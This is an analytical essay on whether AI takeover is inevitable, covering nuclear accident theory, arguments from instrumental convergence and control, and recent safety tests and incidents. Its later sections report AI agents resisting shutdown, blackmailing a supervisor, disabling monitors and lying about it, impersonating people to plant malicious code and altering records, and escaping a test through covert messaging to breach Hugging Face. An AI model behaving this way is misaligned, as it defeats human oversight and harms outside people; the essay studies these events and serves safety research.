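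Sagan found many such incidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

In a more worrying case, the United States kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a backup, so that the crew could report whether the base had been attacked if communications failed. In 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, the radar and the backup would have gone silent together, much as in a real attack.

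Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that organisations have political reasons to hide their failures, which makes it harder to learn from them. His evidence undermines the idea that a good safety record means everything is working as planned. It gives weaker support to the claim that a catastrophe must eventually happen, because someone or something stopped every incident. Neither theory gives an expected failure rate, so both are consistent with decades of near misses without a nuclear war.

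### Accident theory applied to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI companies. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made managers more confident that the damage was acceptable, so the standard could slip without anyone being reckless.

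Barkett and colleagues find the same process in AI. Competition pushes companies to release models quickly, and each release that passes without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Safety researchers' warnings may not reach the people who decide on releases, and companies largely define and run the evaluations that are supposed to constrain them. The paper draws on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases show how this kind of drift works but not how often it leads to failure.

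*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, is more optimistic. It discusses the July incident, reported by Fortune (2026), in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The essay compares this with the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the early internet. The worm led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team, and the essay argues that society should likewise learn from limited AI accidents.

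This advice is sensible for accidents that people can recover from, but learning from accidents can't protect anyone from a first takeover, which would be lasting. The essay also doesn't show that the incident fits Perrow's theory. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, applying his theory to a particular use of AI requires explaining the interactions involved. Similarly, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that testing each component against its specification doesn't reveal how the whole system will behave in use.

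### Luck or control

The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that people are too confident that leaders can control nuclear crises, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. Because past crises ended without nuclear war, officials and scholars tend to assume that someone was in control. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he criticises his field for a "survivability bias" and defines nuclear luck. Roughly, people were lucky if they escaped because of something other than their own control, as with the blocked stairway on B-59.

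*Too Close for Comfort*, a report by the think tank Chatham House, argues that the world has been lucky and finds that individuals prevented nuclear disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017) disagrees in *“On the brink”—really?*. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear war. If careful people stopped one incident after another, luck alone does not seem to explain the record.

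Both views fit parts of the evidence. Arkhipov's decision came from judgement, but it was lucky that he, the brigade's chief of staff, was on that submarine and still on the tower. The long-run risk depends heavily on how likely each incident was to end in war, which a count of incidents can't establish. Tertrais's 12 technical incidents come to about one every six years. If each had a 1 percent chance of starting a war, the risk would be about 0.17 percent a year, or 15 percent a century. At a 10 percent chance each, it would be about 1.7 percent a year, or 81 percent a century. The true number of incidents is probably higher because, as the political scientist Andrew Bennett notes, governments keep some of them secret.

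### What survivors can learn from surviving

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies dismisses warnings about AI partly because earlier predictions of doom, such as mass famine and overpopulation, failed. These failures are fair evidence that people exaggerate dangers. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would be left to record it, so any list of past extinction predictions will contain only failures, however good the forecasters were.

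The same problem affects near misses. Suppose half of all near misses killed everyone. The survivors would remember only those that ended well, and on average they would count half as many as if none had been fatal. They might conclude that such events were rare and that people handled them perfectly.

A long period without catastrophe is some evidence that the risk is low, because such a period is more likely if the risk is low. Some people object that survival is no evidence either way, because nobody could have observed anything else. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that they are wrong. If fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, you have good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though you wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit you. The objection is also weaker for nuclear war than for extinction, since a war in 1962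 would probably have left many people alive to record it.

Even without this problem, a record free of catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) assesses the safety of space settlements using the statistical "rule of three". Under this rule, after *E* years without an event, the upper 95 percent limit on a constant yearly risk is about 3/*E*. The 77 years without nuclear war since the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 give a limit of 3/77, or about 3.9 percent a year. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be 46 percent. If it were 0.1 percent, the chance would be 93 percent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one.

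The record for AI is far shorter. If the danger of a takeover began in 2023, three years without one would rule out only a constant risk above about 63 percent a year. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but companies replace their models every few months, and a safe year with one model is weak evidence that the next is safe.

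## Arguments that takeover follows once capable systems exist

Advanced AI has a short record, so the case for expecting a takeover rests mainly on argument. The best-known argument is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a capable AI system with the wrong goal would have a reason to take power from people, even if nobody gave it a desire for power. Some writers conclude that a takeover is almost certain once anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Others think the argument shows only that a takeover is possible.

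### From goals to power

The argument relies on two theses that Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers, and it can't prove anything if someone switches it off. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a system wouldn't start to care about people just because it became more intelligent.

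A system that seeks power must also be able to get it. A superintelligence might do so through persuasion, new weapons or the stock market. Systems with only human-level abilities might do so through force of numbers, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts power-seeking systems with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

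The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the argument uses orthogonality. They think a system clever enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals, and would give up senseless or immoral ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

A better objection, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that developers choose the training data and methods, so the goals of real systems won't be a random sample of all possible goals. The argument for takeover then depends on whether power helps with the goals that systems actually end up with. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, goes further and argues that people can build advanced AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own. He may be right, but Carlsmith expects companies to want systems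 that plan and pursue goals, because they will be more useful for many tasks.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, draw the most pessimistic conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. Their argument has five main steps:

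1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. They adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody understands the result well enough to choose its goals.
2. Training produces goals that are only loosely related to what the developers rewarded. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people went on to invent contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.
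3. A superintelligence with such goals would have no lasting use for people. It might want their resources, and it would have a reason to stop them from building a rival.
4. It would win. Someone who plays a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can predict the result.
5. Nobody gets a second try. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough.

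The claim is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone is bound to do so, and they call for an international agreement to stop its development. Of the three links, they treat the second and third as nearly certain once somebody has built the system, but they think people can still break the first. On their view, the catastrophe becomes inevitable only once the system exists, so governments can still prevent it today.

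The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of the argument. Evolution couldn't look ahead, examine a brain or retrain a creature with the wrong desires, whereas developers can test a model in thousands of situations and change it when it behaves badly. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and added that a system whose goals differ somewhat from what people want need not be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that developers test behaviour, not goals, and that a clever system with bad goals would behave well for as long as it expected to be tested.

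The fifth step is stronger, because there must be a first time that a system could win. But it is unclear how much that system would differ from its predecessors. If abilities grow slowly, the first system able to take over will closely resemble the last one that wasn't, so tests of the earlier system will be good evidence about the later one. If abilities grow quickly, perhaps because AI systems are doing the research, those tests will be much weaker evidence. Even with slow growth, a system might deceive its testers by behaving well only until rebellion would succeed.

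### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence run together three different claims:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

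Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI system might likewise find power useful and still not want it at humanity's expense.

Defenders usually fill this gap by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A system would threaten humanity only if it cared far too little about people losing power, or valued something else so much that it outweighed that concern.

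In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone tells a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and got a refusal, with the explanation that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He thinks Russell's story fits systems that take their goals from a simple formula, but not systems that have learned what people mean from vast amounts of human writing.

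GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a model can understand that mass tumours are a bad idea. It is much weaker evidence of how a powerful system would act, because a system with dangerous goals would have strong reason to give the same answer, and models in tests have sometimes acted against values they profess. But Thorstad is right that the known examples of misaligned goals fall far short of what the argument requires. Many come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

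### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If the agent ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75 percent chance that its favorite is one of the three that require staying on, in which case it would prefer to stay on.

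They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

(1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most value the agent could collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the value of *s* itself, and *γ* is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the values among states give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A similar result holds for which action is best. Since shutdown usually leaves only one future, avoiding it is better under most shuffles.

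Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it supports a prediction of catastrophe. He argues that power in this sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, and that an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad also shows that the result is easy to reverse. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem favours going there. Either developers can solve the problem by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are nearly equivalent. In the second case, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

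His deepest objection is that real agents don't get their values from a shuffle. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have those values merely by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, even though it increases the number of shuffles in which he would prefer to.

This objection defeats any attempt to derive a probability of takeover from the theorem. A better argument would need evidence about the goals that training tends to produce. For instance, developers reward systems for finishing long tasks, and a system can't finish them if it is shut down. That is a reason to expect some resistance to shutdown, and it doesn't depend on counting possible goals.

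Thorstad also asks for proof that a *wide range* of agents would pursue catastrophic power, which is more than his opponents need, since a single system might be enough for a takeover. How much this matters depends on whether that system could overpower all the others and the people trying to stop it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

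| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
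| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 percent and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent. He stressed that the numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

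Carlsmith's original figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show where his doubts lay. Granting the first two premises and keeping his probabilities for the rest gives 9.9 percent, so being certain that people will build such systems less than doubles his estimate. Granting the first four gives 0.4 × 0.95, or 38 percent. So in 2021 he thought people would more likely than not regain control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. He expected such damage to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, but warned that these responses could come too late if AI improved very quickly, or fail if safer systems were less competitive.

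The main objection to this method is that it commits what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him even odds at each stage, which put his overall chance at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. The mistake was to estimate the odds at later stages without accounting for success at the earlier ones. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chance of surviving the fourth should go up.

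People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so every extra step tends to lower the final probability. Someone who never gives a single step more than 90 percent can't get above about 53 percent for six steps, however good the evidence. An outcome can also sometimes happen even if one of the steps doesn't. For instance, companies might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2.

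Carlsmith discussed these problems and pointed out that merging the steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require many things. As a check, he redid the estimate with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He acknowledged that this check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepted that his total was a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit the premises.

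### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years.

The first is a **technical plateau**, in which nobody learns how to build extremely powerful AI. Some people doubt that "superintelligence" makes sense, because intelligence consists of many abilities that may not add up to a single quantity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that larger language models won't learn to plan well without new designs, and others expect developers to run short of human writing to train on. In an earlier paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad doubts that AI systems could improve themselves at a runaway pace, because good ideas get harder to find and one slow step can hold up all the others.

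These are serious reasons to doubt a sudden leap, but they give less reason to expect a permanent plateau. Marcus's objection concerns one method, and researchers have thousands of years to find another. Cappelen and colleagues add that a takeover might not require superintelligence, because millions of systems with human-level abilities could run much of the economy and many of the world's weapons.

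The second way to survive is a **cultural plateau**, in which humanity bans the research. People would have to agree that AI is dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same, and the ban would have to last. Cappelen and colleagues think a large accident might bring about such a ban if it were clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to blame on a fixable defect. Preventing an accident could therefore make a later catastrophe more likely. Suppose a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people should be ready to use an accident to win support for a ban, but not that anyone should cause accidents or let them happen.

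The third is **alignment**, in which powerful systems exist but their goals lead them to spare humanity. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict because people and AI systems will want the same resources, and because people plan to control the systems. Even an AI with no interest in people wouldn't solve the problem, because if it left Earth, AI companies would build another one that stayed.

Rory Svarc, a critic of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, points out that countries also have conflicting goals but don't usually destroy each other. In their published replies, the three answer that countries deter each other because their strength is roughly comparable, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence. They concede that instrumental convergence alone may not lead to destruction, but they think the danger grows if people treat AI systems harshly, for example by constantly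 replacing them and frustrating their goals. This addition to the argument is useful because people can change how they treat AI systems.

The fourth is **oversight**, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goal is to destroy them. Safeguards usually depend on something fallible, such as a person noticing the danger or a switch working. AI could help improve safeguards, but its new abilities may still outpace them at times. If oversight worked well, companies might treat the extra safety as a reason to build more powerful systems. Over thousands of years, even small risks could add up, although occasional dangerous periods don't by themselves make disaster certain.

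Leonard Dung proposed a fifth way humanity might survive, which Cappelen and colleagues accept: there might be many superintelligent systems, and the aligned ones could restrain the rest. If each system has an even chance of being aligned, humanity has an even chance of survival when there is only one. With many systems, about half would be aligned, and if they bargained with the others, people might keep about half of the world's resources. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, and the misaligned ones might be stronger because they had fewer restrictions.

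### What the layers add up to

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four ways to survive as layers of protection and estimate the chance that all of them fail. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. At 90 percent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. An optimist who assumes 10 percent gets 0.01 percent.

The paper also gives less uniform estimates. Someone with most faith in alignment might put the layers' chances of failure at 90, 80, 50 and 60 percent, which gives about a 22 percent chance that all four fail. Someone with most faith in a ban might choose 95, 70, 80 and 90 percent, which gives about 48 percent. For a hesitant pessimist who thinks each layer has between a 75 and a 95 percent chance of failing, the paper gives a range of 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be about 32 percent (0.75⁴).

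They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Even if there is an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, alignment and oversight together would need a 75 percent chance of success in the remaining cases to keep the overall risk down to 5 percent. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks the risk is negligible, but it assumes that the chance of a plateau saving humanity isn't much higher than 80 percent. Their definition of disaster also excludes some AI takeovers. They would count humanity as having survived if AI systems ruled the world but left people free in their private lives.

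Multiplying the four numbers is correct if each one is the chance that a layer fails *given that the earlier ones have failed*. Estimating each layer separately and then multiplying would be a mistake, because the layers can fail for the same reason. Fierce competition, for instance, could prevent a ban, cut short alignment work and weaken oversight. The table below shows the effect if there is an even chance that a single shared cause determines the outcome for all four layers, and they are otherwise independent.

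| Each layer's chance of failing | All independent | Even chance of a shared cause | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 28% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 78% | 90% |

Shared causes of failure matter much more when the layers look fairly good, because people are then relying on having several. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) similarly argues that someone with no idea how likely each layer is to hold should expect a higher risk than a simple calculation suggests, because of how the layers are related. But one layer's failure can also strengthen another, making the risk lower than independence would imply. For example, a failure of alignment could cause an accident that frightens governments into a ban.

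Dung's objection applies to the method as a whole. Any way to survive that isn't on the list makes the true risk lower than the estimate, so the estimate is an upper bound. A fifth layer with an even chance of failing would cut it from 6.25 percent to about 3 percent. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, where the real reason is unlikely to be one that nobody thought of. The comparison favours their method, because people know from experience why friends skip parties and have no such experience of surviving superintelligence.

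Carlsmith's method has the opposite bias, toward underestimating the risk. He multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster, so each added step lowers the result, and counting any routes he missed would raise it. Cappelen and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities that each layer of protection fails, which makes their estimate too high if they missed a layer. Neither result is evidence that a takeover is inevitable, because the probabilities being multiplied were not measured, and all are below 100 percent.

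Much public criticism of these arguments is about priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who has questioned how much serious attention such worries deserve. People can reasonably disagree about how much attention a danger deserves, but that is a separate question from how likely it is.

### Whether control is impossible

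Some researchers claim to have shown that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, which would bear on inevitability more directly than any probability estimate. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues base their proof on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's code, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code, and does the opposite. If D runs on its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. That is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

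Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program called Harm that can always determine whether running a given program would harm people. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that first runs the calculation and then does something harmful. That program harms people if and only if the calculation stops. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm can't exist.

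The proof is sound, but it is about *all possible* programs, so it may still be possible to check a particular one. For example, a program that counts down from ten and then quits will clearly stop. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in much the same way that no program can identify every computer virus without error, but antivirus software is still useful.

A checker can also avoid the halting problem by rejecting any program it can't verify. Linux does this with certain small programs that users ask it to run inside its core. It runs one only if it can establish that the program is safe and will finish, so it rejects some harmless programs. Engineers who wanted a checkable AI could likewise design it so that a checker could verify it, and refuse to run anything else.

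The practical obstacles are much more serious than the theorem. Today's leading models consist of billions of numbers that nobody arranged to be easy to check, and nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough for a checker to use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet it. Nobody has done this for a general-purpose system. Any such proof would be only as reliable as its model of the world, and a system that was easy to check might be less capable than its rivals. These are good reasons to expect the work to be hard, but they don't show that it is impossible.

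In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people can't fully understand, predict or control a system much more intelligent than they are, and that every form of control has a flaw. In one example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it may stop in the middle of a motorway. If it uses its own judgement about what is best for the passenger, it is safer, but the passenger is no longer in control. He also argues that no system can obey the order "Disobey!", since obeying it would mean disobeying it.

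Yampolskiy's paradox shows only that some orders make no sense, and nobody needs a system that can carry out contradictory orders. His example of the car shows a real trade-off, but people accept such trade-offs whenever they hire an expert. His strongest point is that developers should have to show that people can control a superintelligence before they build one, which nobody has yet done. That is a reasonable demand when the danger might be irreversible, although the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

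Avoiding a takeover also requires much less than full control. People who can't predict a chess program's moves can still unplug the computer. Yampolskiy would answer that a superintelligence could foresee and prevent this. But it would do so only if its goals gave it a reason to, so his thesis can't show that a takeover would follow unless the argument about power-seeking also succeeds.

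## Tests and incidents: how AI systems behave and what stopped them

If the argument about power-seeking is right, capable AI systems should sometimes resist shutdown, gather resources nobody gave them and mislead the people in charge. In 2025, researchers got AI models to do some of these things in staged tests. In July 2026, AI agents did similar things on the open internet, to organisations that had no part in any test. People regained control each time. How reassuring that is depends on whether what stopped these agents would also stop a more capable system.

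### Resistance to shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most comprehensive shutdown test so far, as Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They gave thirteen leading models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

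These models had been told to finish the problems, but no one had told them to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 percent when it was told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

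*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, highlights another of Schlatter's results. Most models resisted shutdown more when the order to allow it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes) than when the order was in the user's message. Developers usually intend the system prompt to carry more authority, so they would want the opposite.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, repeated the test on three models with clearer instructions. All resistance disappeared when they explained that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. It also disappeared when they told the models the reason for the shutdown, which was that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing that. Eagerness to finish the task, together with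 confusing instructions, explains the results better than a wish to survive, but either cause could keep a system from stopping.

Nothing was at stake in this test, and the researchers could have ended any run from outside. *The Law of Stop* adds that a model's resistance takes effect only when the surrounding program carries out the model's output. Engineers can put a safeguard at that step, provided the model can't tamper with the program. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, some agents did replace part of the system that ran their commands.

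### Blackmail and sabotage

A different kind of test gives a model a reason to do harm. In the best-known example, from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest model, manage a fictional company's email. The model read that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm that day and that he was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

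Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models from several developers. In a version where the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new plans, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 of 100 trials. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Instructions against such behavior reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

*The Law of Stop* cites another experiment, in which models tried to disable the mechanisms that monitored them and kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of follow-up questions. In other exercises it describes, models sabotaged the work of human overseers. They succeeded as much because the overseers had become trusting and stopped paying close attention as because the models were skilled. A more capable model would probably make that problem worse, since people check less when a system is usually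 right.

### Whether staged tests reveal stable aims

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future models will probably do so too unless developers intervene. He denies that this makes them likely to resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. Schlatter's study tested a single task, solving maths problems, which involved no harm to anyone. Clearer instructions removed the resistance except in some cases, which came mainly from Grok 4.

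Most of this is fair, but the point about Grok 4 is weaker than it looks. All three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time until someone thought to tell them not to, and people who deploy an AI agent can't list in advance everything it shouldn't do.

Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the blackmail scenario was real before it acted. It blackmailed the supervisor in 55 percent of the trials in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This is evidence against the critics' argument that the scenario is so contrived, with an affair and a deadline in the same inbox, that the model may simply be continuing the story in the obvious way. However, what a model writes about its beliefs does not always reflect them. The result also means that a model that recognises tests could look much safer than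 it is.

If a few words can move a rate from over 90 percent to almost zero, the test shows that a model will take certain actions when the situation favours them, not that it has a fixed aim. We need to look at real cases to find out how often such situations arise outside staged tests.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set agents a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. It was an ordinary test, run 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations.

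Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. At least one such action occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent), 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

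In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

AISI attributes the overstepping to the agents' persistence combined with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

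AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and its evidence so far is mixed. If an agent thought the maintainer was fictional, we would learn less from its behavior about how willing it was to deceive real people, but the maintainer would have been in the same danger.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

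A more capable agent might have written more convincing code or avoided the unusual traffic that exposed this one. The barrier between the test machines and AISI's other systems held, but no agent tried to break through it, so the incident doesn't show how strong it was.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester announced further cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts to break into outside systems had succeeded. Anthropic had disclosed its own cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Neither design nor limited ability prevented those breaches.

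### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest incident of the summer began in a similar test at OpenAI. The two main accounts of it are OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

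On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. But they all had access to the same internal store of software packages, and on 8 July some of them began using it to leave each other messages. Agents also exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet.

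Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one of them found login details that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally made public. On 11 July, agents used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on a Hugging Face server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers. They also copied private data and code.

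The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time weren't capable of causing a loss of control. The break-in doesn't refute that, because the agents never gained lasting control of anything. But they discovered new flaws, divided up the work and continued for days without human direction, so the judgement is much less reassuring than it was in February.

### What the agents were trying to do

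Many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. On average, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

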